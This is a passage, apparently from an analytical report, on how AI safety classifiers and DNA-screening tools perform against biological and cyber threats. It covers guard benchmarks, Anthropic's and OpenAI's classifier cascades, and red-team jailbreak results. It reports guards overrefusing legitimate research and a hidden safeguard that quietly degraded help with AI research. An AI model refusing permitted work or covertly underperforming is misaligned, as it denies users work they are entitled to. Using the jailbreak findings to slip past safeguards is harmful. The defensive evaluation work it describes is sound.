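Llama Guard 4 flagged threats 21 percentage points more often than harmless work. With samples this small, a guard that couldn't tell them apart would show a gap that large somewhat more than one time in 20. At the same rates, in the imaginary service with 10 harmful exchanges in 10,000, Llama Guard 4 would catch 7 or 8 of the harmful exchanges and raise about 5,500 false alarms.

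Its balanced accuracy is close to Grok 4.6's 62%, which is a reason to interpret both results cautiously. Grok was tested under different conditions, with access to tools and on the whole benchmark. It also split its errors more evenly between the two sets, so it looks better on a measure that requires more than 50% accuracy on both.

Shieldstral returns a score instead of a verdict, and no threshold made it useful. At its most aggressive setting, it caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the legitimate work. A randomly chosen threat outscored a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time. Random scoring would average 50%, and with 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, 41% is within the range expected from chance, though LatchBio describes the ordering as backwards. Shieldstral gave its highest score to a routine request for a toolkit to modify *Salmonella*, which Llama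 Guard 4 passed.

The test was difficult for all six guards. Most were not trained for biology, and only Llama Guard 4's list of categories explicitly includes biological weapons. None could run a program to identify a sequence, so a guard had to recognise it from training or infer the danger from the rest of the request. A human biologist without a database would struggle too. LatchBio argues that safety classifiers should still be able to handle biological weapons, because these are a central concern for AI developers. That is a fair reason not to rely on these guards for biology, but the test doesn't measure how well a purpose-built biology guard would work.

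Long sequences also sometimes made WildGuard repeat a meaningless phrase or write out invented sequences instead of giving a verdict. The other five guards did not do this. A service using such a guard has to decide in advance whether to block or pass a request when the guard returns no readable verdict.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The category codes that Llama Guard 4 returned with its "unsafe" verdicts cast doubt on whether it flagged threats for the right reasons. It applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to threats. (The 34 presumably counts individual runs, since it refused only 22 legitimate tasks.) That research included an Ebola vaccine and an analysis of drug resistance in flu. It labelled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", a category unrelated to biology.

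LatchBio infers that the guard noticed a script or sequence file in the request and treated it as suspicious code. If so, the 76% is weak evidence that the guard can detect biological danger. Llama Guard lets developers delete categories, and a developer whose product has no code interpreter might reasonably delete the code interpreter category. That could remove almost all of the catches, because the guard cited the weapons category on threats only three times.

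The category code is imperfect evidence of what caused a verdict. Llama Guard writes it after the verdict, so the guard could have responded to something relevant and then assigned a poor label. LatchBio could check directly whether the guard was reacting to the presence of a file by attaching the same kinds of file to harmless, plainly worded requests and removing the files from the threats. If it was, it would flag the harmless requests and pass the threats.

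Other labels were stranger. Qwen3Guard classified a project to control malaria with genetically altered mosquitoes as "Sexual Content", and a study of the relationships between flu strains as a "Jailbreak". Llama Guard 4 classified an Ebola diagnostic test as "Code Interpreter Abuse".

The routine tasks that guards refused most often tended to contain the name of a disease or hazard. Five of the six guards refused the *Salmonella* toolkit, the malaria project, work on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of a meningitis virus. Four refused the Ebola test. This pattern resembles the keyword bias that Tasawong and colleagues found in guards reading prose. The same bias is a plausible cause here, but LatchBio did not test this by replacing the names and rerunning the tasks. It is hard to see a genuine concern behind the multiple sclerosis refusals, since the disease is not infectious.

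OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which mentioned dual use (research that could help or harm) in at least two-thirds of its runs. The model still classified the request as harmless in 84% of the runs on threats. In one of those runs, a supposed crop-improvement project concealed a hazard, and the model labelled it normal gene editing without examining the construct. For the malaria project, its reasoning acknowledged the defensive purpose, but it classified the detailed engineering as a policy violation.

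LatchBio noticed that the guard wrote more before correct verdicts than wrong ones on threats, but more before wrong verdicts than correct ones on routine tasks. It speculates that longer reasoning uncovers hidden threats but also leads the guard to refuse harmless work. The median word counts suggest a simpler pattern, which is that the guard writes more when it refuses a task than when it allows one, whether or not the task is a threat.

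| Task | Guard found a violation | Guard found no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 343 words (correct) | 141 words (wrong) |
| Routine | 321 words (wrong) | 202 words (correct) |

The guard wrote more whenever it reported a violation, whether or not the report was correct. Length therefore predicts the verdict better than it predicts whether the verdict is right, and these figures don't show that making the guard reason for longer would improve its accuracy.

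### How DNA suppliers check an order

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, but their screening tools work on the sequence itself. The usual method, similarity search, cuts the ordered sequence into overlapping windows and finds the closest match for each in a database of known sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2023 US guidelines for this screening. Under these guidelines, a 200-letter window is a "sequence of concern" if its best match belongs to a regulated organism or toxin, unless the sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism.

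Tools also compare the proteins that the DNA would produce. Three DNA letters specify one building block of a protein, and several triplets can specify the same block, so different DNA sequences can encode an identical protein. Translating the order into protein before comparing it removes these differences, much as converting a SMILES string to its standard form removes differences between ways of writing the same molecule.

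The guidelines recommended reducing the window to 50 letters by 2026. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible DNA sequences of that length, so two unrelated ones will almost never match by chance. But related organisms share long stretches inherited from a common ancestor, which causes many of the method's false alarms.

Laird and colleagues, working with the US standards institute NIST, tested six screening tools on 999 fragments with the labels removed. Half came from genes linked to disease in regulated bacteria and viruses, and half from harmless organisms. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. Their counts imply an average recall of about 98.5% and a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Of the 33 harmless fragments that at least one tool flagged, 17 came from a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*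 that has dangerous relatives.

These rates are far better than Llama Guard 4's, but the test was much easier. NIST chose clear cases in which the dangerous fragments were unique to regulated organisms. LatchBio's threats include disguised sequences and attempts to get past this kind of screening. Several of the study's researchers work for organisations that develop the tools, although NIST prepared the test and kept the answers from them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of guards and screening tools on the same material.

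Tools disagree more on harder sequences. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, ran four tools on about 1.1 million sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, their harmless relatives, and common laboratory material. The tools reached a consensus on 80.5% and contradicted one another on 4.4%, while the rest had too little evidence either way. On sequences from the regulated organisms and toxins alone, consensus fell to 52.8%.

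"Consensus" overstates the agreement, because one tool's flag was enough if no other tool cleared the sequence. Much of the uncertainty is biological. Most genes in the anthrax bacterium have little to do with what makes it deadly, and nobody yet understands many of them. A tool that flags a gene because of the organism it came from can therefore be misled, much as a guard can be misled by the word "Ebola".

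### What a match leaves undecided

A flagged order normally leads to a check on the customer, not an automatic refusal. The sequence search identifies the material, and staff then find out who wants it and whether they have a legitimate reason. A guard that reads a single request has to judge both the material and the requester in one verdict, usually with no reliable information about the requester.

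An AI service could run a similarity search on attached files, much as ChemCrow looked up chemicals on a list. This would probably help it detect a known virus under a false name. It would do less to reduce false alarms, since even an accurate search might flag the material in an Ebola vaccine project. The service would still need a way to find out what the work is for.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that a US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen sequences of 50 base pairs (letters) or more. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. It does not cover privately funded buyers, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close.

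Replacing the sequence search with a language model that reads the paperwork would bring back the original weakness. In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) tested a panel of five language models on known toxins and harmless proteins. The panel caught every toxin and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless proteins. But it read only a database entry giving each protein's name, source and function, not its sequence. Entries for known toxins tend to describe them as toxic, and a dishonest customer would not supply such a description.

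In the same study, when the toxins came from a family missing from its reference list, a basic similarity measure had to flag everything to keep misses within the required limit. Commercial tools are more sophisticated, but any comparison with known sequences becomes less informative as the resemblance weakens. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening tools could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and that updated tools detected far more of them.

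### Predicting what a sequence does

Function prediction is meant to detect danger without relying on resemblance to a listed sequence. A protein's folded shape largely determines what it can attach to or break down, and two proteins with quite different sequences can fold and act alike. Software trained on many known proteins can learn some of these patterns and estimate what an unfamiliar protein would do.

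Current methods can't predict everything a protein might do. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue that screening can start with the narrower question of whether a tool can confidently rule out one specific harmful function. A model built for that function would label each sequence as cleared, probably having the function, or uncertain, and staff would review orders in the last two categories. The group proposes starting with protein toxins, whose workings biologists understand relatively well, and using the new models alongside similarity search.

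One difficulty is that false alarms add up. If k separate models each wrongly flag a share f of harmless sequences, and their errors are independent, the share flagged by at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 50 models each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a harmless sequence is about 39%. Real models would share some errors, which would lower this figure, but Abel and colleagues also expect a large collection of independent models to scale poorly. They suggest combining predictions of several molecular properties into one profile instead. Short fragments are also a problem because they carry less information about function.

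Tests of these models need the same care as tests of guards. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that software can solve some sequence benchmarks from simple statistics, such as sequence length or letter proportions. They also cite SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the predicted danger of the protein sequences it wrote. Developers therefore have to examine the sequences as well as count the refusals to find out whether a model's output is hazardous.

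## Cyber and biology classifiers in service at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have described the filters that LatchBio could observe only from outside, and have published some figures for them. Nearly all the figures come from the companies' own tests, and few cover both misses and false alarms for the same system.

### A cheap screen, then a stronger classifier

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from the rules, so it can change what the classifiers allow by rewriting the rules and retraining.

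Anthropic's first-generation classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately. In the company's tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. A harmful answer could also look harmless when checked without the question. A single classifier that checked both together more than halved successful jailbreaks by human testers, but required 50% more computation.

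The second generation cuts the cost with a cascade. A cheap activation probe screens every exchange. The exchanges it flags go to a stronger stage that combines the probe with the classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The error rates of a cascade follow from those of its parts:

overall recall = r₁ · r₂ and overall false positive rate = f₁ · f₂

Here r₁ and f₁ are the probe's recall and false positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ are the stronger stage's rates on the exchanges it receives. Suppose the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the stronger stage flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 2% of the harmless ones it receives. The whole system then has a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The stronger stage, which uses more compute, runs on only about 5% of the traffic.

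The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because the stronger stage corrects most of them before the user notices. But harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the stronger stage, so those errors aren't corrected. Detecting danger in notation therefore depends on whether the model's hidden states represent what the content is. The cipher experiments by He and colleagues suggest that they do when the model understands the text. A DNA sequence that the model can't identify may be a harder case.

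Over one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which would mean 5 false alarms in the imaginary service with 10,000 exchanges. Ordinary traffic contains few requests that resemble weapons research, so the rate was probably much higher for working chemists and biologists. The cascade added about 1% to computation, as estimated for traffic on another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

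Anthropic reports misses differently, as serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one such vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand. This figure isn't a miss rate, because most jailbreak attempts are poor and an attacker who finds one that works can use it again.

### GPT-5.6: recall without a false positive rate

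OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade, except that the first stage, a fast classifier, decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers do this alongside a conventional classifier. If any classifier flags the message, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

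Checking the topic first makes sense for notation, because a classifier may recognise a sequence file as biology without identifying the organism it comes from. The reasoner then has to judge the danger. OpenAI describes it as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the open model that caught 24% of the concealed threats in LatchBio's test, but trained it specially for this task, so that result doesn't apply to it. In the card's description, neither stage runs a program or searches a database of sequences.

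Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

The card gives the whole cascade's recall on a difficult test set. The set mixes borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators found, and artificial examples.

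| Domain | Checking the prompt | Checking the response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, the two checks mostly miss the same conversations in cybersecurity. Independent checks with these rates would together miss about 5% of cases, but the real system missed 19.4%. Adding the prompt check to the response check raised the share caught by less than one percentage point in cybersecurity and by five points in biology. A third classifier of the same kind would probably add little in cybersecurity, but one that used different evidence, such as the result of running the code, might add more.

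OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, but it acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The safety reasoner performed about as well as the GPT-5.5 version in offline tests, so much of the increase may come from the activation classifiers sending it more material, or from a wider definition of what to block.

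The card does report both kinds of error for the models' own refusals, without the monitor. Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Its share of safe responses to the most severe biology prompts fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI therefore removed most of the needless refusals but allowed a few more unsafe answers. The same two figures for the monitor would be more useful, since it acts on every conversation.

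OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These are also refusals by the model itself, so they can't be compared with the monitor's 80.6%. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards around a model can become stricter even as the model itself gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

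### Fallback and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When a request is flagged, the system usually passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, rather than refusing (The Hacker News, 2026). At launch, this fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). Mythos 5, available to a small group of approved users, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

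With fallback, the classifier only has to find requests where Fable's extra ability might be dangerous, without establishing that they are harmful. Anthropic argues in its Fable 5 system card that the classifiers fire so consistently on cyber tests that the model offers attackers almost nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 does. If so, the safety of a correctly flagged request depends on the weaker model's limits and safeguards.

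Fallback also makes a false alarm cheaper, which changes where the boundary should be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the harm done by a miss and F the harm done by a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the classifier should flag any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If fallback makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, most flagged requests may be harmless, even if the classifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

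Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of extra blocked requests, in which the company deliberately includes requests it knows are likely to be harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One purpose is to make small jailbreaks less dangerous, because somebody who gets slightly past the boundary reaches material that was probably safe anyway.

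### Fable 5 from June to September

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The remaining share, under 5%, includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate. The fallback rate could also be much higher for people who work in the affected fields. If one session in ten touched on security, biology or chemistry and only those sessions triggered fallbacks, an overall rate of 4% would mean a rate of 40% in those sessions.

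More than 40 security leaders signed an open letter that month, mainly to oppose government restrictions on the model. They also wrote that its launch guardrails had been a "source of humor in the cyber community", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch would have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for the model's own.

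Anthropic had also included a hidden safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, the company apologised and made these fallbacks visible too. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. This is a further reason for a wide margin, since someone who sees every fallback can map the boundary by trial and error.

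On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure measures recall on this technique only. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

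Those flags are mistakes by Anthropic's own definition. Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber activities into four groups. It forbids the first group, which includes developing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. It blocks much of "low-risk dual use" as a safety margin. The classifiers are not meant to block the "benign" group, which includes debugging and secure coding.

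On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. After the change, Fable usually answered questions about lab results or symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

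Fable 5.1 followed in September with narrower cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows users to ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to develop exploits for them.

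### Keywords or a wide boundary?

Anthropic says it chose a wide boundary for what its system blocks, knowing that this risked blocking people doing work such as debugging a web form. Another possible explanation for such blocks is that the system reacts to words such as "vulnerability" or "attack", a bias that Tasawong and colleagues found in guards that read prose.

The evidence on biology favours Anthropic, which announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Blocking a question about a blood test was therefore consistent with its stated policy. The cyber case is less clear, because Anthropic did not intend to block secure coding or debugging as categories.

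One result counts against a simple keyword filter. In Anthropic's own test on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. A filter that reacted to the word "exploit" would probably have flagged most of them at the start. (The delay also means that the model did a fair amount of work on each task before the flag.)

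A classifier may still have learned a subtler bias, treating security vocabulary as weak evidence of danger. A wide margin would let that weak evidence trigger a block. Both explanations could therefore be true, but they predict different results on harmless requests and when Anthropic moves the threshold.

| Test | If the classifier mostly follows vocabulary | If it recognises the task and the margin is wide |
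|---|---|---|
| Harmless task, reworded without security terms | Far fewer blocks | About as many blocks |
| Security terms in a plainly harmless task, such as summarising news | Many blocks | Few blocks |
| Threshold raised slightly | Misses rise as false alarms fall | False alarms fall a lot before misses rise |

Outsiders could run the first two tests, because Anthropic tells users about each fallback. They would need matched pairs, like the two scripts that do the same thing but use different names. Only Anthropic can run the third, by plotting recall against the false positive rate at each threshold on a labelled set of requests. The July classifier would be a good one to test, since Anthropic could check whether particular words triggered the extra flags on debugging requests or whether those requests asked the model to do something similar to the reported bypass.

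### Why fewer interventions are not enough

Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and its interventions fall by 60%, from 400 to 160. Two very different changes would produce that result.

| Situation | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions interrupted | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 391 | 400 |
| After, with better recognition | 9 of 10 | 151 | 160 |
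| After, with only a laxer threshold | 4 of 10 | 156 | 160 |

A user would notice almost no difference between the last two rows. False alarms make up nearly all of the total in both, so even a large drop in recall barely changes it. Telling a better classifier from a more permissive one requires knowing how many harmful sessions each missed.

Anthropic's policy change allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code also removed some interventions, without any change in what the classifier could recognise. The Fable 5.1 announcement does not clearly separate false positives from interventions, describing the result as 60% fewer "false positives" in one place and around 60% fewer interventions per session in another. It also describes the August change as an 85% fall in flags on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, while the August post refers to all biology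 fallbacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they flagged essentially every example. This is reassuring evidence about misses, but a test that a classifier passes completely can't show how close it came to failing, or whether the new version is better or worse than the old one on harder cases.

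Another test in the card compares vulnerability searches in source code with searches in compiled programs. Anthropic drew the examples from traffic its own monitoring probes had flagged, and a language model labelled them. The sample therefore excludes harmful requests that the probes missed, so measured recall is likely too high. The test of defensive coding used a broader mix of cyber traffic from older Opus models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this harmless work than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 did. These results are better evidence of a fall in false positives than the count of interventions.

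Attack tests suggest that the narrower cyber classifier did not become much easier to defeat. Anthropic's automated attacker can call the model 400 times, detect when it has been blocked, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. An attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use. Anthropic's August post gives no comparable figures for biology, so the 85% fall shows a large gain in convenience, but it is unknown whether the classifier's ability to recognise danger changed.

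### What government testers examined

Government testers have mostly tried to break these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within a few hours that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it had obtained some harmful steps in longer tasks but could not reliably complete whole tasks in the time available. AISI warned that these interim results did not compare Fable's safeguards with those of other models.

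For testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels, which real attackers would not have. In every round, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, meaning methods that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to block each reported method before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

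Test results depend on the conditions of the test. An open contest to break safeguards similar to Fable's drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. Anthropic points out that contestants could not automate their attacks through its API or rewind a conversation after a block. OpenAI's revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies here.

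The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no numbers from their tests.

These tests measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs, but not how often the classifiers miss undisguised dangerous code or sequences, or how often they interrupt legitimate work. A government tester with access to labelled traffic could measure both, and its figures would be more credible than a company's own.

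### From what the code does to who is asking

Some requests cannot be judged harmful or legitimate from their content alone. An attempt to break into a company's network looks much the same whether or not the company hired the person to do it. Anthropic says that context separates legitimate from harmful work in its high-risk group, particularly who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

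Anthropic's rule on vulnerability searches uses the form of the code as a rough substitute for that context. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code, which a program's owner normally has, but not in compiled programs, which anyone who buys the software can inspect. Anthropic accepts that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons. The rule is easy to apply because a classifier can recognise compiled code far more easily than intent.

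Vetted access supplies the context directly. Its effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds(harmful, given request) = odds(harmful user) × P(request | harmful user) / P(request | honest user)

Suppose a harmful user is 20 times as likely as an honest one to make a certain request. If 1 user in 1,000 is harmful, about 2% of those requests are harmful. If vetting reduces the share of harmful users to 1 in 100,000, about 0.02% are. The classifier has the same evidence about the request in both cases, but a sensible threshold might block it for unvetted users and allow it for vetted ones. DNA suppliers do something similar when they check the customer behind a flagged order.

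Both companies now run access programmes for approved users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders access to some Opus and Sonnet models with weaker cyber safeguards, and will later include Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 to approved researchers, and had enrolled its first participants by the model's launch. OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber and a separate programme for biology research. OpenAI verifies users' identities and requires individual cyber users to turn on stronger account security. It still monitors approved accounts and blocks the most dangerous requests.

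OpenAI can also review an account more closely, restrict it further or ban it if it repeatedly makes requests close to the limit of what is allowed, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. A series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does, as the split tasks in AgentHazard showed. But account history is an imprecise signal, and OpenAI concedes that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

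Vetting can also fail. Criminals can steal an approved account, an approved employee can have bad intentions, and a competent independent researcher may not qualify. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so access depended on location as well as trustworthiness.

Vetting users also does not help when the user is honest and the danger is in the material. The hypothetical developers in *Scam2Prompt* would pass any identity check and still receive code that sends money to thieves. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are not designed to catch such code either, since the company lists scams and wallet theft as outside their scope. Similarly, vetting a biologist does not reveal that a sequence file they receive has a false title. Detecting that requires a search of the sequence itself.
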